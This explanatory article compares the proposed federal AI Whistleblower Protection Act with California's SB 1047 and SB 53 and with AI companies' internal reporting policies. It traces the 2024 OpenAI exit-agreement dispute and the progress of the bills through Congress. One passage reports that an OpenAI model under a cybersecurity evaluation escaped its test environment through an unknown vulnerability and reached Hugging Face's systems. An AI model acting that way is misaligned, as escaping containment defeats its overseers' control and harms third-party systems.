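# Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill compared with other AI whistleblower protections

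## What did the 2024 OpenAI dispute expose, and what did AI companies change on their own?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), or the Grassley bill, is a US Senate bill that would stop employers from punishing workers who report dangers or violations of federal law involving artificial intelligence. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025. A whistleblower is someone, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to a person or body that can act on it. Whistleblower laws mostly work by forbidding retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or any other penalty for making a report. A report shielded in this way is called a protected disclosure.

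California enacted AI whistleblower protections in 2025 through SB 53, a year after its governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. The European Union has a general whistleblower directive that is relevant to its AI Act, and the larger AI companies have written internal whistleblower policies. A 2024 dispute over the documents OpenAI gave departing staff strongly influenced both SB 53 and the Grassley bill.

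### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes theirs) over time. Until May 2024, employees could lose their vested equity when they left. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter, saw the exit agreement and described its terms (quoted in Willison, 2024). It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study of the dispute by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that advises insiders, dates the practice to 2017.

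The papers combined two kinds of contract that are easy to confuse. A non-disparagement agreement is a worker's promise not to criticise the company, often made in return for severance pay or equity. A non-disclosure agreement is a promise to keep company information secret.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, refused the non-disparagement agreement. He announced his resignation on the forum LessWrong in April 2024 and confirmed the refusal in a comment there on 11 May. The equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to keep "my ability to criticize the company in the future". The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied, so he was not free to say everything.

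Piper published her story on 17 May. According to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. In an apology posted the next day and quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the clause and signed off on it. OpenAI later told current and former staff in a memo that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual.

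Five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them from their agreements, while a post on LessWrong estimated that more than 500 may have signed one. The gap shows little, since most people have no reason to announce a release. A more serious limit is that OpenAI changed its own practice but the law did not change, so any other AI company could still write the same clause.

### From the open letter to Grassley's letter

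On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter. Six of them withheld their names. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and to leave vested equity alone when someone voices such criticism.
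2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including criticism in public, so long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. To refrain from retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI's May memo had already met most of the first request. The fourth is much harder for a company to grant, because it amounts to tolerating some leaks. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* quotes Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, who gave OpenAI credit for the policy change but added that employees "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal and a lawsuit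 for damages. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline the company had opened in April.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company was breaking existing law, whereas the open letter had asked for new commitments. According to Sophie Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's approval before staff disclosed anything to federal authorities, and made workers give up the cash awards that whistleblowers can earn. OpenAI responded that its policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed whether the agency acted on the complaint.

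Five senators wrote to Altman that month, and Grassley followed on 1 August. By then his staff had spoken with OpenAI's staff twice and requested records. Grassley (2024) asked three questions, with answers due by 15 August. The first was whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and whether he could see the new versions. The second was how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. The third was how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that period. The second question directly tests the allegation about prior approval, since a company that doesn't require permission should have received no such requests. Luskin notes that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

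### Why a warning about a lawful danger often has no protection

OpenAI's reply to the SEC complaint relied on the phrase "protected disclosures", but few of the disclosures an AI worker might make are protected. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Congress has instead legislated sector by sector, and it has passed no such law for AI. Luskin lists laws covering nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010.

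An AI worker who spots securities fraud can use the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, but only after reporting to the SEC. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Act's ban on retaliation does not cover people who report only inside the company. A worker who spots a dangerous model but no fraud has less protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if no one has broken a law, but that it protects only government employees. Private-sector protections are tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. State law varies, but most states protect only reports of legal violations. New York is the exception, as its law also covers dangers to public health or safety.

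Their example is a recent one. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Had an employee foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee. (Koch also leads AIWI, so the article and AIWI's reviews are not independent of each other.)

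Protecting only workers who report illegal conduct works badly in a field where the rules are only now being written. Twenty-two organisations that back the Grassley bill made this point in a letter quoted by Senator Grassley's office, writing that past disclosures from Silicon Valley often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". The restriction does have an advantage, because a court can compare a worker's report with a statute far more easily than it can judge whether a model was dangerous.

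### Five questions and a test case

The dispute involved three separate issues: Kokotajlo's contract, the signatories' concerns about things that were frightening but legal, and the SEC complainants' access to regulators. A measure can address one of these without addressing the others.

1. Who has protection? Employees only, or also contractors and people who have left?
2. What may they report? Only a breach of the law, or also a danger, and how grave a danger?
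3. To whom may they report it? A manager, a regulator, Congress, the press?
4. What does a worker recover after retaliation? The job, lost pay, damages, or nothing?
5. Can a contract sign the protection away?

An invented case makes the answers comparable. A product engineer and an outside contractor both work at a frontier developer in San Francisco. (A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using computing power above a threshold set by each law.) They learn that a model the company is about to release could help attackers disable hospital networks. The attacks would likely cause $200 million in damage but no deaths, and no law forbids the release. Each tells a Senate committee. The company fires the engineer and stops working with the contractor.

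### What the companies put in writing

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. That three-page policy has been replaced by the thirteen-page Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), which is generous on the first three questions. It applies to employees, interns, the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". It covers ordinary misconduct and, separately, "AI Safety Concerns", defined as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. People raising a concern don't have to identify a broken law or show that the harm would pass a threshold. Staff may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy's examples include the SEC, the California Attorney General and Congress.

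OpenAI lists media leaks as a form of misconduct, and only its policy's appendix for the European Union allows public disclosure, in the limited circumstances that EU law defines. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) also kept its ban on revealing trade secrets, subject to "the right to make protected disclosures". That exception covers only disclosures that the law already protects, so it may do little for an employee who warns about a danger that breaks no law.

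Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had also included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024, after public discussion of these agreements, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had been removing such terms since 1 June. He said that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the old agreements against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic later published a whistleblowing policy, which is narrower than OpenAI's. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Reports go to the officer in charge of that framework, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. Anthropic has not published its policies on violations of law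 and other misconduct.

The remaining three have published less, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Google DeepMind has no public policy of its own, though Google's Code of Conduct describes reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. Meta has a whistleblower policy that only its personnel can read, and told the institute it is drafting a further protocol for AI risks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has said employees may raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies.

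The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria drawn largely from international standards, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One criterion is whether the company explicitly states that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot block a safety report.

| Company | What the public can read | Overall policy score | Score for exempting safety reports from secrecy and non-disparagement terms |
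|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's Code of Conduct | 5.6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 | 7 |
| Meta | Code of Conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 | 0 |
| xAI | Short public statement | 1.0 | 0 |

Google outscores OpenAI without having published a DeepMind policy, because the institute gives credit for what companies report about themselves in a survey. On protection for going to the media when other channels fail, Google gets 10 and OpenAI 5, but outsiders can't check the text behind Google's score. The scores also measure written policies, which a company's conduct can contradict. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, for breaking a non-disparagement agreement. The ruling bars her from promoting her memoir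 or disparaging the company, and each breach could cost her $50,000.

AIWI had sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations on the 2024 policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version met eight of them wholly or in part. OpenAI told AIWI that its revision was already under way. Under the new policy, a compliance team runs the process, and a worker who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30. But a worker who disagrees with the outcome has no stated route of appeal, and OpenAI has not promised not to use attorney-client privilege to keep an investigation's records out of a later retaliation case. The policy also lacks some features that SB 53 requires of internal channels, such as monthly progress updates.

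### What a policy cannot give a dismissed worker

By policy, a company can open a reporting channel or give up a contract term it could otherwise enforce, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2024. But a policy does not normally give a dismissed worker a claim to take to court. AIWI notes that internal policies confer no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies generally hire at will, meaning that they may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. Kokotajlo kept his equity because a reporter published a story, without any court involvement.

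Using a company's internal reporting channel can itself be risky, since an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it does not know has complained. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. That share is high partly because internal reporting is common, and about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers also went to their employer first. The two figures describe different groups, so the difference between them is only a rough sign of extra danger.

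A dismissal in January 2026 shows how hard it is to judge such cases from outside. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister told the *Wall Street Journal* that the allegation "is absolutely false". OpenAI denied any link between the dismissal and the concerns she had raised at the company, Frank Landymore reports. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) already banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, but under such a policy the company itself decides whether it has broken the rule.

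The engineer and the contractor would face the same difficulty. If their employer had OpenAI's policy, it would cover both of them, the contractor as someone "providing services". The hospital risk would count as an AI Safety Concern whatever the size of the damage, and a Senate committee would be a permitted recipient because OpenAI's list includes Congress.

Anthropic's published policy is less certain to cover the pair's warning about hospital networks. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Cyberattacks fall under a separate compliance framework. The warning might therefore not count as a report of a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the pair would have to hope that one of the unpublished policies covered it. At xAI, they would have to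 argue that a Senate committee is a "government agency" and that the threat was imminent. The Future of Life Institute found no stated exception for safety reports in Meta's secrecy or non-disparagement agreements, so Meta could still use a contract against them.

Even OpenAI's policy falls short on the fourth question. Anyone who retaliated against the pair could face discipline, up to dismissal, but OpenAI promises the pair no reinstatement, back pay or damages for losing their work. They could complain to the company's compliance team, though OpenAI provides no outside body to hear their case.

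## What would Grassley's bill protect, and how far has it got?

Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would let a dismissed AI worker complain to the Labor Department, with further recourse to the federal courts. The bill, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, is ten pages long.

### Who may report what, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work, so there is no minimum employer size or computing power, and the employer does not have to build AI. A nurse at a hospital that uses AI to sort patients would have the same protection as a researcher at OpenAI.

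These people could report three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an AI system at or beyond the state of the art;
- a violation of federal law related to AI, or committed while developing, deploying or using it;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

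In each case a reasonable belief is enough, so a worker who turns out to be wrong can still have protection.

The danger clause is the main reason AI policy lawyers like the bill. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the bill the "gold standard" for federal AI whistleblower legislation. The clause protects workers who report a *failure to respond* to a danger, which is slightly narrower than protecting people who disclose a danger, as Bullock and Sayidali and colleagues describe it. An employer could argue that it was already dealing with the risk, or that nobody had told it there was one. A cautious worker would tell a manager first, in writing, and give the company time to answer.

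The bill makes reporting internally safer than the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act does, because it protects workers who report to a supervisor or to anyone at the company with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It also protects workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress, or who help with an official investigation. It does not protect telling a journalist, posting online or consulting an independent expert.

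### What counts as substantial and specific

Congress wrote this phrase for federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. The leading case is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), about a chief of the US Park Police who lost her job after warning that her force was understaffed. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many such cases, looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. A harm that could arise only under improbable conditions does not qualify, and an imminent harm counts for much more than a distant one. Other courts would not have to follow that decision, but they usually interpret a phrase borrowed from another law in light of earlier cases about it.

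This suits some AI warnings better than others. Someone who warns that next month's release will help criminals break into hospitals has a good claim, while someone who warns that the company's research may in ten years produce a system no one can control has a much weaker one. Yet loss of control was among the risks that worried the signatories of the 2024 open letter.

Companies could fairly object that they can't tell in advance which warnings qualify, since AI researchers themselves disagree about what is dangerous. Sayidali and colleagues reply that the standard is neither new nor unusually broad, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. That puts the bar well below SB 53's catastrophic risk threshold. The reasonable-belief rule also helps, because a court would only have to decide whether someone with the worker's knowledge could sensibly have thought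 the model was dangerous, not whether it was.

The clause on violations of federal law may be the more loosely drafted one. Read literally, its reference to violations "committed during" the development or use of AI could cover payroll fraud at a company that happened to be training a model at the time. Congress could fix this by deleting "committed during" and keeping "related to".

### From complaint to courtroom

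For enforcement, the bill borrows the procedure in 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), the airline whistleblower statute of 2000. A case would go like this:

1. The worker files a complaint with the Labor Department. The airline statute allows 90 days from the retaliation.
2. The department notifies the employer and investigates, using the contributing-factor test. The worker need show only that the report played a part in the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway.
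3. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe the worker, it can order reinstatement straight away. The employer can object and get a hearing, but the objection does not suspend the reinstatement.
4. If the department has reached no final decision after 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal district court. Either side can have a jury.
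5. A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, which include legal fees. The department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy.

The contributing-factor test matters most when an employer gives another reason for a dismissal, as employers nearly always do. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law with the same burdens of proof, does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate. The "clear and convincing" standard the employer must meet is also higher than the "more likely than not" standard in ordinary civil cases, so an employer could not win just by offering a plausible alternative explanation.

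One of two problems with how the bill fits these pieces together is the deadline. A worker can sue only after first complaining to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no deadline for that complaint, so the airline statute's 90 days would apply. Someone who missed that deadline would normally be unable to sue, even though the bill allows lawsuits up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the worker learns the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten years.

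The long time limit appears to come from Dodd-Frank, which has the same periods but lets workers go directly to court. In the Grassley bill, it would mainly help people who complained on time and then waited years before suing. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2010, when it extended the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline, also originally 90 days, to 180 days.

The other problem is the burden of proof. The bill applies the airline statute's burdens to complaints at the Labor Department, but its paragraph on district court cases covers only juries and time limits. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly extends the same burdens to court. A judge might well infer that Congress wanted one test throughout, but an employer's lawyers would argue that a worker who moves to court has to meet a harder test of causation. Adding one sentence that extends the burdens to court would remove that argument.

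### The engineer and the contractor

Grassley's bill would cover both people in the test case, and the Senate committee they told is an eligible recipient. The bill sets no minimum that the $200 million in likely damage must meet, and it doesn't require any deaths. The danger is also fairly specific, because there is an identifiable target and the model is about to be released. Their main difficulty would be showing that they reasonably believed the company was failing to respond. That should be easy if the company planned to release the model without fixing the problem, but harder if it had delayed the release to work on safeguards.

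If the engineer earns $300,000 a year and spends 18 months out of work with no other income, back pay would be $450,000, which the bill would double to $900,000 before interest and damages. The contractor's remedy is less clear, because seniority and back pay are terms made for employees. Compensatory damages for the lost contract, or an order restoring it, would fit better. Both the engineer and the contractor could lose these remedies if they waited four months to complain.

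### What a contract could still do

The bill bars employers from using "any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" to waive these rights, including clauses that force a worker into arbitration before seeking relief. So an employer could not defeat a retaliation claim by citing a worker's promise to get the company's permission before talking to a regulator. Chris Coons's office, in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), presents the bill as a response to severance and non-disclosure agreements that discourage people from going to the federal government.

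However, the bill would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo in his dispute with OpenAI. His equity was at risk because he refused to promise silence, not because he had reported something to an agency or a manager. The bill does not protect public criticism, so a company could still ask departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and enforce it if they criticized the company in a newspaper.

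The bill also sets no penalty for putting an invalid clause in a contract. The SEC has a rule against impeding reports to it, and can fine a company for restrictive wording alone. The SEC's approach has an advantage, since a worker who does not know that a clause is void may obey it.

The Grassley bill is also weak on trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a secret to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Grassley bill adds no similar immunity for reporting dangers that break no law. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an employer could argue that handing over confidential test results was not lawful. A whistleblower would be safest describing the danger without attaching the documents, but that would make the report less useful to whoever receives it.

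### Other omissions

The bill offers no cash rewards. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which gives people a reason to risk their careers. Such rewards would be hard to offer for reporting a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share.

The bill would not require companies to create an internal reporting channel or agencies to investigate the reports they receive. It would protect an engineer who reports a concern to a Senate committee, but it would not require the committee to act. Leaving out these duties seems reasonable for a short employment bill.

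Sayidali and colleagues support the bill and say it gets most things right, including the arbitration ban and the protection of both internal and external reports. But they think it misses some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet, and argue that Congress can address them with measures it has already used in other whistleblower laws.

### The rival text in the House

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. This much larger proposal included audits and safety reporting for frontier developers, as well as its own whistleblower section. According to Bullock, that section protected only people who report a violation of federal law, so it would not cover the engineer or the contractor, who know of no violation. He considers the protection nearly redundant because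 state laws, including California's, already cover such reports.

Bullock also wrote that Trahan's office had signalled it might fix this. But when the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, they dropped the whistleblower section. None of the nine sections in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office deals with retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. By Bullock's standard, dropping the section was a step backwards, since he thought even a flawed federal protection was marginally better than none.

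One possible reason is jurisdiction. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Trahan's office, describes the bill as an update of the draft's Commerce-focused parts, and employment law normally belongs to a different House committee. Obernolte is not opposed to the idea, as MeriTalk's Weslan Hansen quotes him backing the House version of the Grassley bill as "a matter of national security".

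The other dispute is about pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It exempted both generally applicable laws and rules on what happens after deployment. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's practical effect as well as its label. He cited a Supreme Court case on California's ban on selling certain pig meat. The Court treated the ban as a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to regulate. Similarly, a state rule on chatbots might count as a rule on development if companies could satisfy it only by changing how they train models.

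The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower. Trahan's office says it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The narrower scope persuaded the consumer group Public Knowledge to move from opposition to support, but Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the pre-emption would start immediately and never expire.

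The summary names SB 53 as a target. SB 53's ban on firing whistleblowers has a good chance of surviving, because it is not obviously a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Its requirement that companies run internal reporting channels might be less likely to survive. If a court read the clause broadly, California workers could lose state protections without gaining federal ones.

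Whistleblower groups had already rejected such a bargain. In a coalition letter from Transparency International U.S. (2025), they strongly supported the Grassley bill but wrote that federal whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption". The bill itself has no pre-emption clause.

### How far the bill has got

Grassley introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors: Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The House companion, H.R. 3460, has matching definitions, including the coverage of contractors, according to a summary on the bill tracker CongressDocket. The Senate sent Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. PolicySoup's tracker page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) still listed it there in July 2026, with no hearings or other activity.

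In June 2026, Grassley and Coons also tried a faster route, filing nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to S. 4784, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so senators often try to attach other measures to it. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. S. 1792 already covered contractors when Grassley introduced it in 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding that protection.

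The amendment is competing with many others, as the Congressional Record (2026) lists more than 230 amendments to the defence bill on the same day, 24 June. The Senate ordered SA 6115 to "lie on the table", which means that a senator can call it up but it has not yet come up for debate.

The defence bill then stalled. On 14 July a vote to begin considering it got 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 it needed. The last step listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a motion to proceed on 27 July. In 2022 and 2024 the Senate never passed its own defence bill, and committee leaders from both chambers negotiated a final text instead. Grassley and Coons could still get their amendment into a final text negotiated that way, but they would have to persuade the negotiators without first winning a Senate floor vote.

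The FRONTIER Act has not moved quickly either. In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted a committee to debate and amend it in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action that month after the bill was referred to committees on 23 July.

All of these bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Grassley and Coons would then have to introduce theirs again. If Democrats control the new Senate, Grassley would lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee, but this would probably not affect his bill much, because it went to the health and labor committee. A Democrat would then decide whether that committee takes it up, and it might get a hearing because half of its original sponsors were Democrats. Passage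 would still normally take 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so the bill would still need its Republican supporters.

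## How do California's SB 1047 and SB 53 differ from the Grassley bill?

California's SB 53, an AI whistleblower law, took effect on 1 January 2026, while the Grassley bill is still before Congress. SB 53 protects far fewer people than the Grassley bill would, and covers fewer kinds of warning, but it requires more of companies, such as telling staff their rights. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it after the governor vetoed his more ambitious SB 1047.

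### What SB 1047 would have done

SB 1047 was mainly a safety bill for companies that train very large models, meaning those that use more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Its whistleblower provision, Section 22607, would have protected all of a developer's employees and corporate officers, plus any contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. It would also have bound the developer's contractors as employers, so an employee of an outside testing firm would have had protection against that firm.

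These people could report a breach of the bill's safety rules, or a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm even if the company had broken no law. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, whether the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.

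SB 1047 was stricter than the Grassley bill about who could receive a report. It covered only reports to the state Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, so it did not protect warnings to Congress. Either official could publish a complaint, without its confidential parts, if they thought this served the public interest.

Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel, open to contractors' employees, and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. Workers could have used it to report any violation of law, misleading statements about safety, or a failure to tell employees about known risks. A worker who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for an injunction, and the Attorney General could have sued for damages.

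Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not mention whistleblowers, and his objection has less force against section 22607, which would have let staff at a covered company report a dangerous model of any size. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, that 165 industry-side opponents had lobbied against the bill as a whole.

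Newsom then commissioned a report from AI experts. In June 2025 they recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

### Who has protection under SB 53, and for what

SB 53 did not follow that advice. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds a chapter to the state's Labor Code starting at section 1107. It protects covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

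It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, offers a broad and a narrow reading. Under the broad one, the term could cover everyone in information security, because one type of critical safety incident is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that leads to a loss of property. Under the narrow one, it could cover only a company's safety team, or only the members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a worker has to decide whether to speak up before any court has settled the question.

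SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

The employer must also be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 does not require companies to publish their computing totals. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI. Employees of other companies might first have to prove that the law applies to their employer.

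A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, which sounds like the Grassley bill's standard. But under SB 53 the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, and that adds three conditions:

- The model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- All of that harm would come from a single incident.
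- The model would be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight".

LawAI notes that the third condition excludes, for example, a cyberattack directed by a human, however much damage it does. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, an exception the Grassley bill lacks.

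Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53's own transparency rules. The rules require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and none may make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Where reports can go, and what follows

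Covered employees may make either kind of report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", so a company could argue that the phrase covers agencies but not a congressional committee. The Grassley bill expressly names Congress.

SB 53 has two requirements with no counterpart in the Grassley bill. Every frontier developer must give covered employees clear notice of their rights, either by keeping a notice posted at work or by sending a written notice each year and having employees acknowledge it. Large frontier developers must also provide a channel for covered employees to report concerns anonymously, and must send the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. They must share the reports and responses with officers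 and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses.

LawAI found that SB 53 requires only good faith to use its anonymous reporting channel, but protects employees from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee with an honest hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

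Under SB 53, a covered employee can sue for retaliation directly, while only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of the law, according to the National Law Review. Unlike the Grassley bill, SB 53 expressly applies the contributing-factor test in court. A judge can order temporary relief before the case is decided, and must consider how the retaliation might deter colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order.

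SB 53's new chapter provides for legal fees and injunctions but doesn't mention back pay or damages, and Tech Policy Press criticised the law for having no proper set of remedies or time limit for suing. However, the chapter preserves remedies under other state laws, and LawAI expects a successful worker to be able to recover damages. California's general three-year limit for claims based on a statute would probably apply, while the Grassley bill would give workers 90 days to file a complaint.

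California's financial deterrent against retaliation is weak. According to LawAI, the penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the transparency rules.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from entering into an agreement that stops a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, while the Grassley bill would only make such a term unenforceable. Neither would stop a non-disparagement agreement that covers only public criticism. SB 53 also does not restrict forced arbitration. California probably couldn't ban it, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state rules that single out arbitration agreements, but Congress can make an exception to that Act.

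### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, just before the bill passed, limited protection to "covered employees" and narrowed what they could report. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the change "concerning".

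It is unclear who asked for the whistleblower section to be narrowed. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer" questions about who had been involved. His staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance", but neither fact shows that either organization wanted the change.

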